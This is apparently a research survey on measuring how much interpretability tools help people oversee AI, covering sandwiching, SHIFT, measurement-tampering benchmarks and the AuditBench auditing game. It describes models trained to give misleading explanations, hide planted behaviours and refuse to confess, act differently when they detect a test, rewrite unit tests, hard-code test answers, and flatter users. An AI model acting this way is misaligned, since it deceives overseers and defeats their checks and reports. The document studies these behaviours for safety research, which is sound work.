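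A simpler approach is to train models to give misleading explanations, as Zhong and colleagues did in *Pando*. Their target models made yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule. An AI evaluator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. It was also given the target's explanations, the output of one white-box tool, or no additional information.

| Extra information | Accuracy, faithful targets | Accuracy, misleading targets |
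|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, which estimates each input's effect on the decision | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful, and relevance patching worked best when they were not. But the evaluators with white-box tools never saw the explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a tool protects someone who has already read a misleading explanation. The experiment also reverses the usual sandwiching setup, because the evaluator, GPT-5.1, was far more capable than the 2-billion-parameter target.

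### The agent score difference

Accuracy can be a poor measure of oversight when the model is usually honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever the model asserts. With a strong, mostly truthful model, this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, asks whether the model gains more by arguing for the truth. Researchers run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ be the probabilities that the judge gives to the model's answer in each run. Then

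$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

An interpretability tool's effect is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Suppose a tool makes the judge more trusting, so that the probability it gives to the model's answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when the model is honest and from 0.6 to 0.7 when it lies. If the model tells the truth on 90% of two-option questions, the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer rises from 0.76 to 0.84, while the agent score difference falls from 0.29 to 0.25. The tool helped by the first measure, but it made lying slightly more rewarding relative to honesty.

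Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, with a maximum of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, scored 1.37 to 1.42. Consultancy, in which the judge questions one model about the answer it must defend, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so a false answer was almost as convincing as a true one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse.

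The measure is particularly weak for testing white-box tools, because the researchers instructed the models to lie, and that instruction may be visible in the activations. A tool could then expose the lie by detecting the instruction, which would not exist in a model that misled people on its own. Models that learned to mislead through training, like those of Wen and colleagues, would be a fairer test.

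### Choosing the experts and the evaluators

Expert errors usually make a tool look less useful than it is. Suppose the panel answers two-option questions correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are unrelated to those of the evaluators. The measured uplift is then the true uplift multiplied by $2q - 1$. If the panel is right 90% of the time, a true uplift of 10 points is measured as 8 points. The distortion is worse when the errors are related. If clinicians and lay people both make the same plausible mistake, a tool that helps evaluators avoid it will lower their measured accuracy.

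Some tasks are too broad for any single expert, but specialists can still rule out answers in their own fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from these partial judgements. Suppose experts rule out one randomly chosen wrong option on each four-option question. If someone picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, they probably pick each of the other two wrong options about 10% of the time too, so their accuracy is about 70%. The estimate is noisy because any sampling error in the 10% is tripled.

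Progress in AI can also rule out a sandwiching experiment, because the design needs experts who outperform the model. Frontier models now exceed the 90% expert estimate on MMLU, so researchers could not repeat the 2022 experiment with a current model and the same questions. They need tasks, or parts of tasks, on which people still have an advantage. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found one in fact-checking, where an AI rater was more accurate than a typical human rater overall but less accurate than people on cases where its confidence was low.

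Choosing suitable non-experts is harder than choosing experts, because lay people may not be weak in the same way as experts facing a superhuman model. Participants lacked knowledge in the MMLU experiment and time in the QuALITY one. A tool that points to the relevant sentence could help greatly when time is short but be useless to someone who lacks knowledge. An expert facing a stronger model might have both problems, or might be unable to follow the argument at all. Testing a tool on evaluators with different weaknesses would show how much its benefit depends on the weakness.

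Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the evaluator because studies with people are slow. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models had no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. Evaluator strength also mattered in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a weakened AI judge was much less robust than the standard one against a model trained to win its approval, though letting that model answer its critic made up some of the difference. If interpretability tools are like debate in helping people more than weak models, a trial with weak AI evaluators could reject a tool that would have helped people.

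## Tasks in which outputs cannot separate good models from bad

When evaluators in a sandwiching experiment miss a model's errors, a more skilled evaluator might still have caught them by asking better questions. Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, proposed a task that rules this out by having the evaluator choose between two models that give the same outputs on every available input. To succeed, the evaluator has to use something other than those outputs.

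Marks simplifies the models to two classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. The two are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs, meaning that they give the same answer to every input in it. One uses the feature its developers intended, and the other uses a shortcut, a different feature that happens to coincide with the intended one in that set.

Suppose every professor in a set of short biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. One classifier sorts the biographies by profession and another sorts them by gender, so both label every biography correctly. They would disagree about a male nurse, but the set contains none. The evaluator must predict which classifier will be more accurate on biographies in general. Marks calls this the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers.

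### Why outputs leave the evaluator at chance

Call the classifiers A and B, and let a coin toss decide which of them is the good one. Let $H_A$ be the hypothesis that A is good and $H_B$ the hypothesis that B is. The evaluator collects a record $R$ of inputs and both classifiers' answers. The answers are the same either way, so $P(R \mid H_A) = P(R \mid H_B)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H_A \mid R) = \frac{\tfrac12 P(R \mid H_A)}{\tfrac12 P(R \mid H_A) + \tfrac12 P(R \mid H_B)} = \frac12.$$

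The evaluator learns nothing from the record, and any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, and neither does unlimited time or skill.

Because the outputs don't show which classifier is good, evaluators without a tool should pick the good one in about 50% of pairs. If evaluators with a tool pick it in 70% of pairs, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. A no-tool arm is still worth running, because a score clearly above 50% would mean that some information had leaked.

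Classifiers that are only nearly identical leave the evaluator only slightly better off. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the lowest possible error rate for two equally likely hypotheses, which implies that

$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac12\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}).$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the two hypotheses predict the record, from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the classifiers disagree on one biography in 10,000 and the evaluator reads 1,000 chosen at random. The evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing a disagreement, so even someone who always recognises the right answer would pick the good classifier only about 55% of the time.

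The proof does not promise that an interpretability tool will do better. Suppose evaluators judge one classifier at a time, half of them good, and simply follow the tool. If the tool clears a share $\alpha_0$ of the good classifiers and flags a share $\alpha_1$ of those that use a shortcut, then

$$U = \frac{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}{2}.$$

A tool that clears 60% of the good classifiers and flags 80% of the bad ones gives an uplift of 20 points. A tool that flags every classifier gives no uplift. Srivastava uses the same quantity, $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, to measure the quality of an internal probe, which helps only if the quantity is above zero.

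### What the proof assumes

The classifiers' outputs have to match in everything the evaluator sees, including confidence if they report it. For example, a gender classifier might be unsure about a biography without pronouns while a profession classifier is not, and an evaluator who sees both probabilities could tell the classifiers apart.

The evaluator must also be unable to create new inputs. Otherwise, an evaluator who suspected that a classifier relied on gender could write a biography of a male nurse, or delete the pronouns from an existing biography, and see which classifier changed its answer. This restriction is artificial for biographies, but it represents cases where nobody can produce the revealing input or recognise the right answer to it.

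One such task is evaluating a model that can tell when it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same observations during an evaluation, no rule based on behaviour can separate them, however differently the model would act elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply fully when prompts clearly signalled a test and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Models that look the same can also diverge after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that this can happen after a single update, even if the two models had identical outputs on every input.

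These theorems concern the worst case. Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models hide anything, and Santos-Grueiro says behavioural tests remain useful for finding violations.

The last assumption is that the evaluator has no other clue about which classifier is which. If $K$ is everything else the evaluator knows, the posterior becomes $P(H_A \mid K)$, which may not be one half. Someone who learned that A's training data included male nurses and B's did not would choose A without looking at any outputs. Researchers can withhold such facts from everyone or give them to both arms. If both arms get them, the no-tool score may be well above 50%, so researchers have to measure it.

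Knowing only the ambiguous inputs is less of a problem. An evaluator who reads the biographies may notice that gender and profession coincide, but this does not reveal whether A or B relies on gender. Noticing the overlap would help a great deal if the task were to name the shortcut, so the 50% baseline applies only to choosing between the classifiers.

### The hard and relaxed versions

Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem by the data that evaluators may use. In the hard version, they get only task inputs on which the classifiers agree. In the relaxed version, they also get inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but are not told which answer is right. Both versions allow general text, such as the corpus used to train the underlying language model. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version, because developers may not have many inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

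The proof does not automatically cover the relaxed version, in which the models' outputs differ. An evaluator who can work out the right answer to one disputed input may be able to tell which model is good from that input alone. For example, anyone who can read a male nurse's biography can label his profession correctly. The relaxed version is a serious test only if evaluators cannot label the disputed inputs themselves.

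*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had already studied a similar setting by altering standard datasets so that a shortcut predicted every training label. In one dataset, the background was water in every image of a waterbird and in no others. The method trains several classifiers that all fit the training data but disagree on unlabelled inputs, then uses a little extra data to choose among them. Marks's problem provides no labels that would settle that choice, so the evaluator has to look inside the classifiers.

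### SHIFT and the gender shortcut

Marks's main example of progress on the hard version is SHIFT, a method he and his co-authors introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used real biographies of professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, and the balanced set had equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession.

A simple classifier was trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only the ambiguous set. On the balanced set, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%. These figures imply that it identified the profession correctly for roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the male nurses and female professors.

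The researchers then repaired the classifier without using the balanced set:

1. They estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, and kept the 67 most influential.
2. They inspected each feature by reading the texts that activated it most and checking which words became more or less likely when they removed it. The texts came from The Pile, a large general collection. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, essentially because they were about gender. Some, for instance, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
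3. They switched off those 55 features by setting them to zero.
4. They retrained the classifier on the same ambiguous set with the features still off.

The table gives results on the balanced set. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about half the time. The last column shows profession accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of profession and gender.

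| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels from the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by reading them worked as well overall as choosing them with labels that the method was not allowed to use. After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on the balanced set. The researchers also tried the procedure with individual neurons instead of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

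The tools in the CHIVE experiment rarely linked a feature to the behaviour it caused. SHIFT also addresses this weakness by first estimating each feature's effect on the classifier's answers, so the person reading the labels already knows that the feature matters.

One reader of Marks's proposal objected that The Pile must contain texts about male nurses, which would make the experiment closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because some features activate only on female pronouns. Such a feature might respond to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but he considers that an odd hypothesis. He accepts that similar doubts could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

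### What the experiment did not compare

SHIFT shows that a workflow can succeed, but not that a tool improves an evaluator's judgement. The people who judged the features had built the shortcut themselves, so they knew to look for gender. They examined one classifier, without a good one for comparison. Nobody worked without the SAE, and there was no random assignment. The accuracy figures measure how well the repaired classifier performs, not how well an evaluator can choose between two classifiers.

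A much simpler repair works about as well as SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text. Without any SAE, this classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession using an earlier layer of Pythia than the original classifier, and 86.5% using the same layer. The paper also found that SHIFT itself depended heavily on individual words. Removing only the 10 gender features at the model's input layer raised accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% when all 55 were removed.

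The critique reasonably concludes that the biography task is too easy to validate the method. It also exposes a limit of the chance-level proof, which covers only evaluators who inspect outputs, whereas word deletion relies on the training data. A tool could beat output inspection by a wide margin and still add nothing for someone who reads the training texts carefully, so a study also needs input-only controls.

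A reply to the critique accepted the main point but noted that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which words to delete. This advantage may well be the best reason to use an SAE here. The original experiment could not test for it because the researchers knew about the shortcut from the start.

### Shortcuts that evaluators do not suspect

"Why Should I Trust You?", the early and influential paper that introduced LIME, seemed to show that explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts. The study used an image classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to call anything on snow a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without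 snow a husky.

The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations highlighting the parts that had influenced each of the classifier's predictions, and answered the questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

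The changes are large, but the study had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow without LIME if they had looked at the two mistakes again and answered the same questions. Every student also judged a bad classifier, so an explanation that made people suspicious of any classifier would have produced equally good results. And the outputs could separate good models from bad in this case, since the two mistakes revealed the shortcut and 12 students mentioned it before seeing any explanation.

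Another experiment by the same researchers is closer to Marks's problem. Participants chose between two classifiers that sorted messages into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test data and the second 88.6%, but on websites collected separately the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had learned from irrelevant details such as email headers. Most participants who saw explanations of both chose the better classifier, even though its test score was lower. This experiment had no arm without explanations either.

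In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled test. They trained image classifiers to rely on a shortcut, which was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier used a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as using the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and shortcut.

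They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants, chosen at random, heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. The explanations were SmoothGrad, a heatmap of influential pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names; and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. A control condition showed only predictions. The table gives median ratings.

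| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Shortcut classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Shortcut classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who received no warning did not reject the shortcut classifier with any of the explanations, and among those who were warned, only people using TCAV rejected it. The median ratings suggest that SmoothGrad and TCAV may have helped slightly even without a warning, since unwarned people using either one rated the shortcut classifier a point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But the lower rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and an overseer who gave that rating might still approve the classifier.

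Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations directly, without participants. Heatmaps highlighted a hospital's tag on X-rays when the classifier used it, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier did not use it. The husky study could not have detected this kind of false alarm. Background blur was hard to find even for someone who knew to look for it.

All three methods depend on the evaluator's suspicions to some extent. TCAV tests only the concepts that a user supplies, and the other two work best on an image that contains the shortcut. An SAE produces its list of features without a suggestion from the user, which might give it an advantage. A randomised version of SHIFT could test this:

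1. Researchers train many pairs of classifiers, using a different shortcut for each pair, and toss a coin to decide which member of the pair they call A.
2. All evaluators see the ambiguous inputs and both sets of answers, and nobody tells them the shortcut.
3. Evaluators in the tool arm also see the most influential SAE features of each classifier.
4. Everyone says which classifier will do better on the full task.

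The no-tool arm should score about 50%. Using many shortcuts matters because a tool that reveals gendered pronouns may not reveal a blur.

### Measurement tampering as a relaxed case

Deleting a few words would not help with a model that has learned to make its results look good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where developers cannot observe an outcome directly and rely on several measurements of it. A model tampers when it alters the measurements so that the outcome appears to have happened. For example, a coding model might rewrite the unit tests so that they pass.

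One of their four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each run code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has already rigged the shine and description checks. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a fake positive. In a real positive, the diamond is still there.

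The data are split into a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, which includes fake positives. For the untrusted set, the detection method receives the inputs and measurements but not the true outcomes. A classifier that predicts whether the diamond is there and one that predicts whether all three measurements will be positive agree throughout the trusted set but disagree on the fake positives. This is the relaxed version of Marks's problem.

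Methods are scored by their AUROC at telling real positives from fake ones. One method uses cases where the measurements contradict each other, a possible sign of failed tampering. It trains a probe to tell the activations on those cases from the activations on trusted ones, then applies the probe to cases where every measurement is positive. This method scored highest of those tested on the dataset of stories about an AI trying to meet a profit target, but still far below a classifier trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. On three of the four datasets, some methods beat simple baselines, but none did on the fourth, which was about whether programs were correct.

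As with the probes of Mallen and colleagues, no evaluator used these methods, so the scores do not measure uplift. An uplift study would also need evaluators who could not find the answer in the input, but a programmer with enough time can read a vault program and see the robber take the diamond. Researchers could impose a short time limit, as in some sandwiching experiments, but they would then have to measure the no-tool score because they could not prove what it would be.

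Catching tampering case by case is part of mechanistic anomaly detection, the wider problem of flagging outputs that a model reached through abnormal internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that few approaches address this problem directly and that most related work aims at the narrower task of finding backdoors, where a planted trigger changes the output. Its method makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks, without reading activations, whether the model's error on a suspicious input rises and falls with its error on trusted inputs.

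### "True" and "what people believe"

Marks raises the main objection to his own approach. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether intelligent people think they are true. The two agree on every statement that people can check. An SAE might find a relevant feature in each, but someone would have to decide which feature represents truth and which represents what people believe.

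Labellers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Both features would activate in the same way on every text a labeller can check, so by the same argument as before, labellers could do no better than chance at telling them apart. The tool would have replaced a hard question about a model's behaviour with an equally hard one about its features. Gender was easier because anyone can recognise a feature that responds to "she".

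Marks suggests two approaches. The first is to interpret a feature by how it interacts with other features in the model's computation, instead of by the texts that activate it. For example, a feature might represent the intelligence of the person asking a question. It would be a warning sign if the classifier used this feature to decide which answer to give, but harmless if it used the feature to decide how to phrase the answer.

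The second approach is to choose problems in which the bad model has to use conspicuous information. A classifier that predicts what a vault's cameras will show has to use information about the cameras, while one that predicts whether the diamond is in the vault does not need to. Marks thinks a useful interpretability tool should be able to detect this difference, and that failure on measurement tampering problems would be a worrying sign for the field.

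The second reply is stronger because it leads to an experiment that researchers can run now, but it leaves the original case of truth and belief unsolved. Success at spotting cameras would be good evidence about tampering but weak evidence about a model that tells people what they already believe.

### Proven failure and observed failure

If the models' outputs are identical on every input the evaluators can use, and a coin toss assigned the labels, no evaluator without the tool can be expected to score above 50%. If the outputs differ on some input, a no-tool score of 50% applies only to those evaluators, with the questions they asked and the time they had. The score is also uncertain, because evaluators who are right on 50 of 100 pairs have a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60% and may be somewhat better than chance.

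Most failures of output inspection occur when evaluators miss faults that the outputs could have revealed. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the faulty programs that evaluators approved had often passed every test the evaluators wrote, but better tests would have exposed the faults. A tool that helps evaluators catch such faults provides real uplift, but a more persistent evaluator or a future AI agent might find the same faults from outputs alone. This is also true of language models trained to hide a behaviour, because the behaviour has to appear on some input, and an evaluator could happen to try it.

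## Investigating models with planted hidden behaviours

An auditor usually has only one model to examine, no particular suspicion, and limited time to find out whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers reproduce this situation in an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. An investigator who does not know the behaviour examines the model and writes a report, and a grader checks the report against what the team planted. Oversight uplift is the difference in success rates between investigators with and without interpretability tools.

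The design combines an open-ended task with a known answer. Unlike in the prediction tasks, the investigator has to think of the right hypothesis as well as test it. The drawback is that the behaviour is artificial. Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift on natural behaviour and consider it unclear whether uplift on planted behaviour carries over.

In a 2025 game, three of four teams of human investigators found a hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so comparing a dozen tools would take dozens of new teams. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, AuditBench, instead uses an AI agent, which can investigate the same model many times because it keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

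### The AuditBench models

AuditBench contains 56 target models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses geopolitics.

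The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved that way. The second kind of model is trained only on descriptions of the behaviour, but shows it when told that it is PRISM-4.

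Many of these models then admitted the behaviour when asked. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on 9%. A model that confesses so readily is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its faults, so the researchers trained the models not to confess, using two methods. For both, an automated questioner extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote the replies to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models on the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it suppressed confessions more effectively. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

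The planted behaviour also has to be strong enough to find. In 50 test scenarios per model, all 56 of AuditBench's Llama models showed their planted behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to triggering prompts and exceeded ordinary Qwen's rate by at least 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% interval. Only 7 of 13 passed. This does not directly undermine the main AuditBench results, which come from the larger Llama models, but it shows why a benchmark needs such a check. Without one, it is unclear whether an investigator failed because the tool is poor or because the model barely shows the behaviour.

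### The investigator and its tools

The researchers tell the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, that PRISM-4 has a planted quirk and ask it to identify the quirk. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator narrows its findings to at most ten candidate behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then decides whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 in total.

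In the no-tool arm, the agent can write system prompts and converse with the target. Each of the other arms adds one tool, so the comparison measures what the tool contributes beyond ordinary questioning.

Five of the tools are white-box: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. One kind steers the model towards honesty, and the other towards the replies a model gives when forced to begin with a confession. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle return fixed results from 50 general prompts, so the agent cannot choose which text they examine or what question the oracle is asked.

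The black-box tools include prefilling and two other ways of getting the target to write outside its usual role. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues raw text with no chat format. A fourth tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. The first three also come in scaffolded versions, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results.

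| What the agent has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best black-box tool therefore gave an uplift of 22.5 points. Without the helper model, the same technique gave none.

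### Easy and hard targets

The white-box tools helped on only one of the four types of model. On document-trained models with SFT, the easiest type, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average uplift from white-box tools, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 either way |
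| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

Across all 56 models, these effects roughly cancel out. The averages also combine quite different tools. On the easiest models, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, while the other four white-box tools averaged about 51%, 11 points above chat alone. The activation oracle and the other kind of steering did best.

On the hardest models, trained on transcripts and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion, the leading black-box tool, averaged 58% overall, but it succeeded about 85% of the time on document-trained models, which implies only about 31% on the rest. Continuing raw text suits a model that learned its behaviour from raw text, so much of the tool's advantage may come from the way the researchers planted the behaviour.

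Nobody knows which type of test model best resembles a future model with an unplanted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many types. If they had used only document-trained models with SFT, they would have concluded that white-box tools generally help.

### A case where the SAE helped

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with SFT, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool helped in the following way:

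1. It ran the target on the 50 general prompts and recorded the 50 strongest features at each token.
2. A language model removed features about punctuation, formatting and generic assistant behaviour, then discarded tokens whose remaining features had no common theme.
3. The features that were left included several about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems.
4. The agent followed this up by asking the target about AI policy, and found that it was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

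These features stood out because the prompts had nothing to do with regulation. The SAE only gave the agent a subject to ask about, and the agent then uncovered the behaviour through ordinary conversation.

The uplift in this case is 44 points. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The SAE was 44 points worse than either black-box tool. AuditBench gave the agent one tool at a time, so it cannot show whether an SAE would help an auditor who already has scaffolded prompting.

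The case is also unusually favourable. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, and the researchers picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The target was one of 12 models they had used to tune their tools, including the SAE filter in the second step. The case is good evidence that an SAE can lead an agent to the answer, but not that SAEs usually do.

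No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with SFT. When the target had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

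### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output would lead an auditor towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. All three causes of this tool-to-agent gap appeared in the runs.

**The agent under-uses the tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposes behaviours in document-trained models that the agent found in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. The agent also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs or remember to try many of them.

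**Noise distracts the agent.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect. Agents that read summaries of them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries found the model that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

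**The agent does not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.** One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for that kind of cheating. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

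Scaffolding addresses the first of these causes and better filtering the second, while the third may need a more capable investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may depend less on scaffolding. A better agent would probably also succeed more often with chat alone, so its uplift from a given tool could be larger or smaller.

### The same idea, built differently

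A poor result on AuditBench may reflect how the researchers built a tool rather than the idea behind it. Honesty steering had the lowest overall score of the tools in the table, but Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues made it work much better in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). The original tool took its steering direction from a single pair of honest and dishonest transcripts and applied it at every token. Herbster and colleagues used 50 pairs and changed an activation only if it fell on the dishonest side of a boundary.

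On document-trained models, the agent succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs with the new version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% with no steering. Steering therefore slightly reduced the success rate in its original version but roughly doubled it in the new one. Herbster and colleagues did not report results for transcript-trained models, on which the other tools performed worst.

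*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour when asked. The researchers trained one such adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to the AuditBench models. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. The tests used an earlier version of AuditBench, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. Within that version, however, the best tool needed access to the target's weights.

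The adapter may depend on the model having acquired the behaviour recently. For two AuditBench behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues compared models that acquired the behaviour after the adapter was trained with models that already had it when that training began. The adapter reported the behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when the model acquired it afterwards, and 8% to 10% of the time when the model already had it. Auditors looking for a fault that a model has had since early in its training are closer to the latter case.

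### Finding a root cause with an NLA

The paper that introduced NLAs includes an auditing game with a single target and a harder question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that supposedly affect reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly like that.

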